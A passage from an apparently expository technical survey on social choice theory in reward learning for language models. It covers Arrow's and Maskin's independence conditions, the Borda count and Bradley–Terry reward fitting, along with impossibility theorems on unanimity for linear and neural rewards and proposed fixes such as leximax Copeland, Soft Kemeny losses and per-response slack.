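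The Bradley–Terry model also restricts the preference shares. If they followed it, the fitted reward gap between a and b would depend only on P(a ≻ b), not on any third option c. But Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, need not follow any single Bradley–Terry model.

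Another way around the theorem is to collect more than rankings. If annotators scored every response on a common scale, developers could rank responses by their average scores, and the scores for c would not affect the order of a and b. But meaningful scores are hard to get. As Maskin explains, we can check whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but there is no similar test of how strongly they prefer it. Choices between gambles come closest, but they also reflect people's attitudes to risk. People can also exaggerate their scores to sway the result, even when there are only two options.

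Ordinary comparisons cannot replace the scores. An even split between y and y' could mean that everyone is indifferent. It could also mean that 60% of annotators favour y by a reward gap of 1.6 and 40% favour y' by a gap of 10, because Bradley–Terry noise leads some of the 60% to choose y' by mistake. In the second population, y' is better on average by about 3. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn average rewards from anonymous comparisons. If annotators of every type judge every pair, Shirali and colleagues can construct a training loss that leads to the right policy. However, the loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs.

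They also show that the share of a third response among the samples can change how DPO ranks two others. In their example, half of the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has a higher average than the first, 5 against 4.5. DPO also ranks the second above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but it reverses that order when the share is 4%. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

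Developers could also draw one annotator at random and adopt that person's ranking. The probability that a ends up above b is then P(a ≻ b), regardless of how anyone ranks c. Unanimity holds, and no particular annotator always decides. But if 1% of annotators have a favourite response that everyone else finds terrible, the model gives that response 1% of the time. Maximal lotteries, which choose the probabilities from majority margins, are a less crude way to randomise.

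### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Arrow's independence condition rules out spoilers, which Maskin illustrates with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump ≻ Kasich ≻ Rubio, 35% rank Kasich ≻ Trump ≻ Rubio and 25% rank Rubio ≻ Kasich ≻ Trump. Trump wins if only first places count, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win. Under independence, voters who change only their view of Rubio cannot change the order of the other two.

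Maskin argues that the condition is stricter than this purpose requires, and proposes a weaker one. Under it, the collective order of a and b must stay the same if every annotator keeps the same order of a and b and the same number of responses between them. This still rules out the spoiler, since no voter places Rubio between Kasich and Trump. But it allows the reversal at the start of this section, where 60% of annotators move c from below b to between a and b.

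The argument for counting the responses ranked between a and b is that they are evidence of how strongly an annotator prefers one to the other. Suppose an annotator values responses a, b and c at 10, 6 and 1 in some order, but an observer sees only the ranking and has no reason to expect any response to be better than another. The gap between a and b is 9 if the ranking is a ≻ c ≻ b, 4 if it is a ≻ b ≻ c, and 5 if it is c ≻ a ≻ b. For any three distinct values, the gap is larger when c is ranked between a and b.

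With this weaker condition, the impossibility disappears and a single rule remains. Maskin proves that, for a population so large that individuals blend into a continuum, the Borda count is the only rule that accepts every profile, satisfies the weaker condition and has these properties:

- It treats annotators alike and responses alike.
- It responds positively, so a response that annotators move up relative to another cannot fall behind it, and moves ahead if the two were tied.
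- If separate groups produce the same strict ranking, the response at the top of it also comes top for the combined population.
- It is continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in the population cannot reverse a clear collective preference.

The argument is simplest when annotators hold only the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, c ≻ a ≻ b and b ≻ c ≻ a. If a third of the population holds each, the profile is symmetrical, so a and b must tie. The first two rankings both put a directly above b, so annotators can switch between them without affecting the collective order of a and b. The tie therefore holds whenever exactly a third of annotators rank b ≻ c ≻ a. If the share is larger, positive responsiveness puts b ahead. The share is 40% in the 60/40 profile, so any rule with these properties must rank b above a, even though 60% of annotators prefer a to b.

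Later work has generalized Maskin's theorem. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) found that for exactly three alternatives, rules very different from Borda can satisfy unanimity, positive responsiveness, equal treatment and the weaker independence condition, and fail only the requirement about combining groups. Gendler then proved in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) that this requirement is unnecessary with four or more alternatives, for both finite and infinite populations. In *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, Barokas and Nitzan (2025) also extended the theorem to finite populations, using an axiom that limits how sensitive the rule is to small changes in preferences.

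These theorems do not make Borda the only reasonable choice, because Arrow's condition can be weakened in other ways. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) combines a different weakening with five other axioms to arrive at the Split Cycle method, which discards the narrowest majority in each majority cycle and keeps the others. The 60/40 profile has no cycle, so a defeats b under Split Cycle, whereas Borda ranks b above a.

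The choice between the two verdicts depends on whether c's position is evidence of how strongly annotators feel about a and b, which is often doubtful in model training. If c is a paraphrase of b, the ranking a ≻ c ≻ b reveals almost nothing more about the gap between a and b than a ≻ b ≻ c does. Maskin's observer could not tell the responses apart, but a developer who can read them can see that c paraphrases b.

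### Luce's condition of the same name

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced a different condition in 1959 that is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns how people choose from a set of options. If P(y | S) is the probability of choosing y from the set S, Luce's condition requires

$$\frac{P(y \mid S)}{P(y' \mid S)} = \frac{P(y \mid \{y,y'\})}{P(y' \mid \{y,y'\})}$$

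for every set S that contains both y and y'. Adding a third option may take choices away from both, but it must take them in proportion. If all the probabilities are positive, this is equivalent to giving each response a reward r(y) and making its probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With two options, that is the Bradley–Terry model.

Arrow's condition restricts how the collective ranking can change when the annotators' preferences change but the set of responses stays fixed. Luce's condition restricts how people choose as the set of responses changes, with their preferences held fixed. Standard reward learning assumes Luce's condition but violates Arrow's.

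Luce's condition is often false for text, because different responses can mean the same thing. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with the words "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose 60% of annotators prefer cats to dogs and don't care which word for cat the response uses. If the choice is between "cat" and "dog", 60% pick "cat". If "feline" is also an option, 30% pick "cat", 30% pick "feline" and 40% pick "dog". A reward model fitted to the three-way choices gives "dog" the highest reward, ahead of each of the others by log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. If a third word for cat were added, annotators would pick each cat word 20% of the time, and the lead would grow to log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. Training then pushes the language model towards an answer that most people like less.

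Xu and colleagues show that reward learning and DPO can create such perverse incentives when annotators choose among three or more responses. Two other training methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can do so even when annotators choose between only two.

Splitting each three-way choice into pairs afterwards would not fix the example. A pick of "dog" counts as a win over "cat", and a pick of "cat" counts as a win over "dog", but a pick of "feline" gives no comparison between the two, even though the annotators who pick it prefer "cat" to "dog". So "dog" wins four out of every seven recorded comparisons with "cat". If annotators ranked all three words instead, every annotator would compare "cat" with "dog", and "cat" would win 60% of those comparisons.

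## When a linear reward overrules a unanimous preference

Standard reward learning satisfies unanimity when the reward of each response can be set independently, because the rewards then follow the Borda count. But a real reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it works from features that many responses share. Raising the reward of one response then changes the rewards of others. Ge and colleagues proved that reward learning can therefore overrule a preference that every annotator holds.

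### The linear social choice model

A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, its embedding. One way to build a reward model is to take the embedding from a pretrained language model and train only a final layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Ge and colleagues call the voting version of this set-up linear social choice. For a fixed prompt, each response y has a known feature vector φ(y), and its reward is

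$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, \varphi(y) \rangle = \theta_1\varphi_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d\varphi_d(y)$$

Training chooses the weights θ and keeps φ fixed. Each annotator also has a weight vector, which the developers don't know, and ranks the responses by the same kind of sum. An aggregation rule receives these rankings and must return a ranking that some θ produces. Halpern and colleagues call the fixed embedding a convenient special case, since developers often train the embedding along with the final layer.

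A linear reward ranks response y above y' exactly when ⟨θ, φ(y) − φ(y')⟩ is positive, so the ranking depends only on the direction of θ. With two features, each pair of responses has equal rewards along one line of θ values through the origin. Six responses form 15 pairs, and their 15 lines cut the plane into at most 30 sectors, each with one ranking. A linear reward can therefore produce at most 30 of the 720 possible rankings.

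Because the model assumes that each annotator's ranking also comes from a linear reward, a rule can always respect every unanimous preference by copying one annotator's ranking. So when a rule violates unanimity in this model, at least one available ranking would have satisfied it.

### A theorem about convex losses

A loss-based rule chooses θ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{y \neq y'} n(y \succ y')\;\ell\big(r_\theta(y') - r_\theta(y)\big)$$

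where n(y ≻ y') is the number of annotators who prefer y to y'. The Bradley–Terry model corresponds to ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). Ge and colleagues proved that every such rule fails both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency if ℓ meets two conditions:

- Some reward gap has a lower loss than a tie. Otherwise the rule could give every response a reward of zero.
- The loss is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. A function is convex if its slope never falls as t increases, and strictly convex if its slope always rises.

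The logistic loss and two common alternatives, the hinge and exponential losses, all meet both conditions, so switching between them doesn't solve the problem.

The proof uses three responses a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. The version below is for the Bradley–Terry loss. Two thirds of annotators have weights (1, 3) and one third have (−1, 0). The copies a' and b' are shifted from the originals by (−ε, 0), and c' is shifted from c by (−ε, ε/2). The table uses ε = 0.1.

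| Response | Features | Reward for the two thirds | Reward for the one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a' | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b' | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c' | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every annotator prefers c' to c, but the loss is smallest at θ ≈ (0.42, 0.09), which puts c above c'. The fitted model predicts that only 49% of annotators prefer c'. The rule also violates pairwise majority consistency. Two thirds of annotators share the ranking a ≻ a' ≻ b ≻ b' ≻ c' ≻ c, which the weights (1, 3) would produce, but the rule returns a different one.

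Fitting the reward to a, b and c alone shows where the weights come from. Since c has features (0, 0), its reward is always 0, and the two weights can give a and b any rewards. The first-order condition from the Borda proof therefore applies. Response b earns 1/3 of a point against a and 2/3 against c, so σ(r(b) − r(a)) + σ(r(b)) = 1, and r(a) is twice r(b). Response a earns 2/3 of a point against each of the others, so σ(r(b)) + σ(2r(b)) = 4/3, which gives r(b) = 0.47 and r(a) = 0.94. Since r(b) = θ₁ + θ₂ and r(a) = 2θ₁ + θ₂, the weights are (0.47, 0).

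If the copies are first placed exactly where the originals are, each of the three original pairs occurs four times, and the pairs of a response with its own copy add only a constant to the loss. The best weights are still (0.47, 0). Moving the copies by a small ε changes these weights only a little. At (0.47, 0) the reward of c' is −0.47ε, below the reward of c, so for small enough ε the fitted reward still ranks c above c'. The general proof takes the same steps, but adjusts the share of annotators and the position of c' to suit the loss.

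Ge and colleagues print the larger group's weights as (1, 1), not (1, 3). With (1, 1), that group would give c' a reward of −ε/2 and prefer c, so the preference would no longer be unanimous. Any weights (1, k) with k above 2 would work for this position of c'. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) notes that the proof contains an incorrect value of θ and that the theorem holds once that value is corrected.

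### A limited budget of reward differences

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the length of θ. If annotators agreed about everything, training could keep lowering the loss by lengthening θ, which would widen every reward gap in the right direction. But when some annotators prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large gap in either direction gives a high loss. This disagreement limits the length of θ, and pairs that occur often or have very different features have the most influence over its direction. In the example, c and c' are a single pair with almost identical features, so they have little influence.

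For c' to rank level with c, θ₂ would have to be twice θ₁, making the gap between b and c three times the gap between a and b. But annotators split two to one on both of those pairs, so the logistic loss is lower when the gaps are similar. If each pair of responses has a total weight of 1 and ε is tiny, this change would raise the loss on the other pairs by about 0.05 and lower the loss on c and c' by only about 0.23ε. When c and c' are further apart, their comparison has more influence, and at ε = 0.8 the fitted reward ranks c' above c.

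Hollender and Kraiczy show that limiting the length of the learned weight vector θ can cause the failure even with one annotator. Suppose the annotator has weights (0.5, 1), and the responses are u at (1, 0), v at (0, 0) and w at (−0.1, 0.1). Their rewards are then 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the annotator prefers w to v. Without a limit, training would rank all three correctly and keep lengthening θ. If θ must have length 1, however, the logistic loss is smallest near θ = (1.00, 0.06), which gives w a reward of −0.09, below v's 0. The comparisons of u with v and u with w both favour a large first weight, and together they outweigh the comparison of v with w, where the difference is small.

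Any weighted average of the annotators' weight vectors respects unanimity, because if every annotator's weights give a positive score to the difference φ(y) − φ(y'), so does their average. But minimising the loss need not produce such an average. In the six-response example, the only average of (1, 3) and (−1, 0) with a second weight of zero is (−1, 0), which points the opposite way from (0.47, 0).

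The reversal itself has a small effect, because c and c' are nearly the same response and their fitted rewards differ by only 0.04. KL-regularised training with β = 5 would raise the odds of c against c' by about 21%. The wrong weights can do much more damage on responses outside the data. For example, both groups prefer a new response with features (−2, 1) to c, giving it rewards of 1 and 2 against 0 for c. The weights fitted at ε = 0.1 give the new response −0.76 and c 0, and at β = 5 that gap would multiply the odds of c against the new response by about 44. If annotators had compared this response with the others, those comparisons would have influenced the fit. The risk is therefore greatest for kinds of difference that are rare or small in the training comparisons.

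### Polynomials and small neural networks

Linear rewards are very restrictive, but more flexible rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, loss-based rules can still fail both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even when annotators rank linearly. The proof requires a loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. The logistic loss meets these conditions, but the hinge loss doesn't because it isn't strictly convex.

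Their motivation comes from methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the comparisons. They treat each principle as an annotator. Unanimity is easier to achieve among a few principles than among thousands of people. Violating it is also harder to justify, because that means preferring a response that is worse by every principle.

The simplest case of the proof uses a linear reward (degree one) and only four responses. We can call the first feature helpfulness and the second harmlessness. One principle has two thirds of the weight and ranks responses by helpfulness, and the other ranks them by harmlessness.

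| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| d | δ | δ |
| e | 0 | 0 |
| f | 1.521 | −2.041 |
| g | 1.876 | −2.752 |

For any small positive δ, both principles prefer d to e, and they disagree about every other pair. If d and e had identical features and the other rewards could be chosen freely, the logistic loss would be smallest with rewards of 0 for d and e, 0.52 for f and 0.88 for g. The only linear reward with these values has weights very close to (−1, −1). As δ shrinks towards zero, the fitted weights approach these weights, so the reward falls when a response becomes more helpful or more harmless, and e ranks above d.

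This example is sensitive to δ. By δ = 0.02, the fitted reward again ranks d above e, although f and g are more than two units away from both.

For polynomials of degree k, the construction has k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. Hollender and Kraiczy place most of them on k parallel lines, with k + 1 on each. When d and e coincide, the same linear reward again gives every response its ideal value. Because of the arrangement on lines, no other polynomial of degree k or less does so, and using the higher-degree terms would only increase the loss. Separating d and e slightly then reverses the unanimous preference, as before.

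Hollender and Kraiczy also study neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features and replaces negative values with zero, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the units plus a constant. They prove that for every fixed number of units, two or more, there is a case in which the best network violates unanimity if its parameters must stay within a certain finite bound. This theorem doesn't cover pairwise majority consistency. The proof places many responses on each flat piece of a particular network's reward surface, which forces every optimal network to have the same slope near the unanimous pair. It uses 27 responses for two units and 1,683 for ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

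In all these theorems, the size of the model is fixed before the responses are chosen to make it fail. But for any finite set of responses with distinct features, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one its own reward. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Borda result then applies and unanimity holds for those responses. So the theorems don't show that a large reward model will overrule unanimous preferences in its training data. However, a perfect fit to that data doesn't guarantee unanimity for new responses.

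### Rules that use only majorities

If the sizes of the majorities distort the fit, developers could keep only the majority verdict on each pair. With free rewards, this gives the Copeland rule, which satisfies unanimity and both majority axioms. With linear rewards, Ge and colleagues show that fitting to majority verdicts still guarantees pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. Their second impossibility theorem shows that, with or without a loss function, no rule that uses only majority verdicts and must return a linear ranking can satisfy unanimity on every profile.

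The proof uses nine responses, each with four features. Responses p₁ to p₄ each have a 1 in one feature and 0 in the others, and n₁ to n₄ have a −1 instead of the 1. The ninth response, q, has features (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

No linear reward can put q first. Let M be the largest absolute value of any weight in θ. The reward of q is one fifth of the sum of four weights, so it is at most 0.8M, but one of the other eight responses has a reward of exactly M. Geometrically, q lies inside the shape whose corners are the other responses, and a linear reward is always highest at a corner. A compromise between other responses can therefore be unable to win, however popular it is.

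In this case q is very popular. There are five annotators, and each ranks one of p₁ to p₄ first, q second and n₁ to n₄ last. At most two annotators share a first choice, so q beats every other response by majority. The rule nevertheless has to put some response above q. Whichever it chooses, there is a profile with exactly the same majorities in which nobody ranks that response first:

| Response the rule puts above q | First choices of the five annotators |
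|---|---|
| p₁ | p₂, p₃, p₃, p₄, p₄ |
| p₂ | p₁, p₁, p₃, p₃, p₄ |
| p₃ | p₁, p₁, p₂, p₂, p₄ |
| p₄ | p₁, p₁, p₂, p₂, p₃ |

Everyone ranks q second, so all five annotators prefer q to any other response that nobody ranks first. The annotators' lower choices can be arranged so that the majority on every pair is the same in all four profiles. A rule that uses only majorities must then return the same ranking for all four, and that ranking violates unanimity on at least one of them. If the rule puts one of n₁ to n₄ above q, it violates unanimity on all four profiles.

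The theorem relies on the rule treating a 3–2 majority the same as a 5–0 one. In the first profile everyone prefers q to p₁, while in the other three profiles the majority is only 3–2. Rules that also take account of which pairs are unanimous can satisfy both axioms.

### How often it happens in real rankings

Ge and colleagues and Hollender and Kraiczy constructed their examples to produce the failure. Nasipuri and colleagues measured how common it is in data from a group deliberation experiment. In the experiment, groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. For each trial, Nasipuri and colleagues combined 500 of these groups, represented each of the 2,000 statements with 768 features, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward.

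The fitted reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. These rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. If the population were evenly split on every pair and people chose independently, all five people would agree on only one pair in 16, so a large part of this agreement was probably not due to chance.

Nasipuri and colleagues designed a method to avoid such reversals. It also used a linear reward and the same features, but it reversed only 0.4% of the unanimous pairs. So most of the reversals came from fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, not from the limits of the features. Both rates were measured on the rankings used in fitting, so they are weak evidence of how often either method would reverse unanimous preferences on new statements. The embedding was fixed throughout, so the rates may differ for reward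 models whose developers train the embedding too.

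## Methods that restore unanimity and majority agreement

With linear rewards, training on the standard losses can produce a ranking that contradicts unanimous preferences or differs from a ranking that the majority supports on every pair. Proposed fixes change the loss, the procedure for choosing the weights, the reward model or the comparisons.

### Fitting to majority verdicts

The simplest change is to count each pair only once, in the direction the majority prefers. Ge and colleagues define the majority-based loss as

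$$L^{\mathrm{maj}}(\theta) = \sum_{(y,y')\,:\,P(y \succ y') > 1/2} \ell\big(r_\theta(y') - r_\theta(y)\big)$$

They prove that minimising it satisfies pairwise majority consistency if ℓ never decreases and some reward gap has a lower loss than a tie. For the logistic loss, suppose some weights θ produce the majority ranking. Multiplying θ by a large enough number widens every reward gap in the right direction and brings the total loss as close to zero as we like. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and that pair alone adds at least 0.69 to the loss.

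This proof allows rewards to grow without limit, but practical training often restrains them, for example with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Because the majority-based loss treats the data as if a single annotator had made every choice, Hollender and Kraiczy's one-annotator example applies to it and shows that limiting the length of θ can reverse a preference. Even without a limit, the loss doesn't guarantee unanimity, because no linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee it.

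### Filling the ranking one position at a time

Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that also uses the list of unanimous pairs, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top down. For each position, it goes through the remaining responses in order of Copeland score and takes the first one that passes a test. A response passes if there are weights θ that do all of the following:

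- keep the positions already filled
- put this response above all the others that remain
- rank every unanimous pair as the annotators do.

Each requirement says that some response y must rank above some y', so the test is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The program looks for weights θ with

$$r_\theta(y) \ge r_\theta(y') + 1 \quad \text{for every required pair } y \succ y'$$

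The margin of 1 rules out ties but not any strict ranking, because multiplying θ by a large enough number widens every gap to at least 1.

The nine-response example from the impossibility proof illustrates the rule. Response q beats every other response by majority, but no linear reward can rank it first. In the profile used here, the five annotators' first choices are p₂, p₃, p₃, p₄ and p₄.

| Position | Response tested | Copeland score | Result |
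|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | 8 | Fails, because no linear reward puts q first |
| 1 | p₁ | 6 | Fails, because all five annotators prefer q to p₁ |
| 1 | p₂ | 6 | Passes |
| 2 | q | 8 | Passes |
| 3 | p₁ | 6 | Passes |

In the profile where nobody ranks p₂ first, the majorities are the same but the unanimous pairs differ, and the rule puts p₁ first instead.

The test enforces unanimity, and at least one response always passes because the rule could copy one annotator's ranking. The rule also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, because when the majority preferences form a ranking, the Copeland scores put the responses in the same order. If a linear reward can produce that ranking, each response passes the first time it is tested.

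Ge and colleagues prove that their method satisfies two more axioms. Majority consistency requires a response to come first if more than half the annotators rank it first. Such a response has the highest Copeland score, and it passes the test for first place because at least one annotator's ranking puts it first. Winner monotonicity requires the top response to stay on top if an annotator moves it up and changes nothing else. This can't raise any other response's Copeland score or undo a unanimous preference. The responses that failed the test therefore fail it again, and the winner still passes because any new unanimous preference favours it.

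These guarantees cover the order of the responses that annotators ranked, but many weights can produce that order. In the earlier six-response example, where c and its near-copy c' were the unanimous pair, weights of (10, 40) and (100, 250) both satisfy the final linear program. Both groups of annotators prefer a new response with features (−2.8, 1) to c, whose reward is always 0. The first weights give the new response a reward of 12, but the second give it −30, which ranks it below c. The reward of a is 60 with the first weights and 450 with the second, compared with 0.93 under the Bradley–Terry fit. Since reward gaps determine how far training shifts the model's probabilities, developers would need some other way to choose the weights and their scale.

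Ge and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't need complete rankings, only the majority direction of each pair and the list of unanimous pairs, which developers could estimate by sampling. But unanimity is hard to estimate. If 100 annotators all agree about a pair but each makes a mistake 5% of the time, the recorded votes are unanimous only 0.6% of the time. Small panels can appear unanimous when the population is divided. If 70% of people prefer y, three random annotators will all choose it 34% of the time. If the list of unanimous pairs has many false entries, it may be impossible for any linear reward to satisfy, and then, as Nasipuri and colleagues note, the rule cannot fill even the first position.

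### Separability and Kemeny's rule

Leximax Copeland violates separability. In the form Ge and colleagues use, this axiom requires that if two groups of annotators separately produce the same ranking, their pooled data also produce it. In their counterexample with seven responses, Copeland ranks a first and b second for a group of five annotators and for a group of three, but ranks b first for all eight together.

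In the group of five, b beats a by 4–1 but loses to two other responses by 3–2, while a loses only to b. In the group of three, a beats b by 2–1 and beats every other response, but all three annotators prefer b to the two responses that beat it in the group of five. Pooling the votes turns those two losses into wins, and b still beats a, so b beats every other response. If the features allow every ranking, leximax Copeland is the same as Copeland, so this counterexample applies to it too.

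Kemeny's rule returns the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the annotators, counted over all pairs. The rule is separable, meaning that a ranking that is best for each of two groups is also best for both together, because the groups' disagreement counts add up. The linear version chooses only among rankings that a linear reward can produce. It keeps separability and pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues found that it can violate unanimity.

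Their example has six annotators and 20 responses, which form one pair and six triples. All six annotators order the pair the same way. In each triple, five annotators share an order and the other has the reverse. The features prevent any linear reward from matching the more popular order in all seven sets. Each triple contains three comparisons, so reversing one raises its disagreements from 3 to 15, while reversing the pair raises its disagreements from 0 to 6. The rule therefore reverses the unanimous pair, because this gives 24 disagreements in total and keeping the pair's order would give at least 30.

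Developers could force the rule to respect unanimous pairs, but Ge and colleagues show that it would then lose separability. A pair that is unanimous in one group may not be unanimous in the pooled data, so pooling can remove the constraint and change the ranking.

A rule can satisfy both unanimity and separability. One such rule assigns a fixed weight vector to each possible ranking and adds up the annotators' vectors. The sum respects unanimity, as an average of annotators' weights does, and if two groups' sums produce the same ranking, so does their combined sum. But such a rule generally fails pairwise majority consistency, because a large minority can shift the sum away from the majority's ranking. Ge and colleagues leave open which other combinations of axioms linear rules can satisfy.

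### Smooth losses for Copeland and Kemeny

The number of disagreements jumps when two responses swap places and is constant otherwise, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. An and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth step. If Δ is the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the other, their Soft Kemeny loss is

$$\ell(\Delta) = \sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$$

As the temperature τ shrinks, the loss approaches 0 when the reward agrees with the annotator and 1 when it disagrees. The rewards with the lowest loss then provably approach a ranking with the fewest disagreements among the rankings the reward model can express.

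With linear rewards, this is the linear Kemeny rule, so unanimity can fail. In their table, An and colleagues list both linear Kemeny and rules that use only majorities as satisfying unanimity. Both entries are correct when each response's reward can be set independently, but Ge and colleagues disproved them for linear rewards.

Developers could use the Soft Kemeny loss with ordinary comparisons, without collecting several judgments of each pair. However, it may be hard to minimise. When the reward misorders a pair by a wide margin, the logistic loss is steep, but the Soft Kemeny loss is nearly flat. At Δ = −10τ, its slope is about 1/5,500 of its maximum, so training may never correct the mistake. The theorem describes the minimum but doesn't show that training will reach it.

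An and colleagues also propose a Soft Copeland loss. With k and μ as adjustable constants, it is

$$\ell(\Delta) = -\tanh\!\Big(k\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac12\big)\Big) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the second term keeps the rewards finite. They prove that, for a single pair, the lowest loss gives the majority's choice the higher reward. But the logistic loss also does this, and with more than two responses the logistic loss leads to a Borda count. A further theorem shows that a score calculated from a fixed reward function approaches a count of wins, but not that minimising the loss produces the Copeland ranking.

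When k is large and μ is tiny, the loss approaches Kemeny's rule. Each agreement with an annotator contributes about −1 and each disagreement about +1, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements has the lowest total. When μ is large, the reward gaps stay small and the tanh term is nearly linear, so the rewards follow the Borda scores if annotators compare all pairs equally often. To get the Copeland ranking, developers would have to replace individual choices with the majority choice for each pair.

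An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences among five, seven or nine alternatives, each with its own free reward. The preferences came from consistent utilities, near-ties or cycles. In a second experiment, each comparison came from one of several hidden groups with different utilities. Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner in that experiment, while the Bradley–Terry loss often did not. Soft Copeland usually chose the Copeland winner when the majorities were clear. This result doesn't distinguish Copeland from Kemeny, since both choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

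The Bradley–Terry ranking stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences came from consistent utilities, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If a larger utility gap means a larger majority, as in standard models, Borda and Kemeny should both rank the alternatives by utility. The difference could therefore come from sampling noise or incomplete optimisation, but not from the choice of voting rule.

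### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues relax the linear reward instead. They add a separate number, called slack, to the reward of each response:

$$r(y) = \langle \theta, \varphi(y) \rangle + s_y$$

The earlier reward could not rank b first because it depended only on length, but adding slack would allow it to. If responses a, b and c have lengths 0, 1 and 2, then θ = 1 and a slack of 1.001 for b give rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2, so b ranks first.

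With enough slack, any ranking is possible, so they look for the smallest total that satisfies the axioms:

$$\min_{\theta,\,s} \sum_y |s_y| \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(y) - r(y') \ge \eta \ \text{ for each retained majority preference } y \succ y'$$

The margin η is a small positive number. Each weight must stay between −1 and 1 because larger weights could make the slack look less important than it is.

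If the majority preferences form a cycle, no reward can satisfy them all, so the method has to drop some. It orders the responses by how many others beat them, from fewest to most, and drops every majority preference that contradicts this order. As with Copeland scores, this order respects every unanimous preference and puts a Condorcet winner first, so the method keeps all the unanimous preferences and all of a Condorcet winner's wins.

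The reward with slack therefore satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency on every profile. Unlike leximax Copeland, it doesn't assume that annotators rank linearly. It also requires solving only one linear program, whereas leximax Copeland could require about two million for 2,000 responses.

The total slack measures how much the method departs from a linear reward. For m responses, it is never more than η⌊m²/4⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, because the method can always set all the weights to zero and use slack to space the responses η apart, centred on zero. Four responses would then have slacks of 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, whose absolute values add up to 4η. Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that need at least half this maximum by placing all the responses very close together in feature space.

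They point out that the total stays below a constant if η is at most about 1/m². This bound offers limited reassurance because developers choose η, and shrinking it also shrinks the reward gaps that the method guarantees. Too large an η may also make slack necessary even when a linear reward could satisfy every requirement with a smaller margin.

A new response has no slack value, because the method calculates slack only for responses that annotators have compared. Developers can therefore use only the linear part on new text, and the weights that minimize slack may rank responses badly without it. In one example, a single annotator ranks four responses, and the weight that minimizes slack reverses four of the six pairs, although a weight with the opposite sign would reverse only two.

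Nasipuri and colleagues address this by adding a penalty on the linear part:

$$\lambda \sum_{y \succ y'} \max\big(0,\ \eta - \langle \theta, \varphi(y) - \varphi(y') \rangle\big)$$

This penalizes the weights for every retained preference they violate or satisfy by too small a margin. A larger λ emphasizes the linear part more and may increase the slack, but the total never exceeds (η + D√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where d is the number of features and D is the largest distance between two compared responses.

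The penalty has the same form as Ge and colleagues' majority-based loss, and the method uses only majority preferences. Their impossibility theorem therefore applies to the linear part, which must violate unanimity on some profile. The axioms hold only for the complete reward, which includes the slack.

In experiments with artificial data, where 11 annotators ranked 50 responses with 25 features, the linear part of the penalised method violated fewer majority and unanimous preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry reward. The gap widened as the annotators' rankings became more varied. On the group deliberation data, with 500 groups in each trial, the share of retained preferences that the linear reward reversed fell from 17.51% to 1.39%. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or 92% of the violations, although Nasipuri and colleagues describe it as a 16.12% reduction.

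The large improvement appeared only with all 768 features, not in a repeat experiment that first compressed them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

| Features | All pairs reversed, penalised slack | All pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, penalised slack | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
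| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
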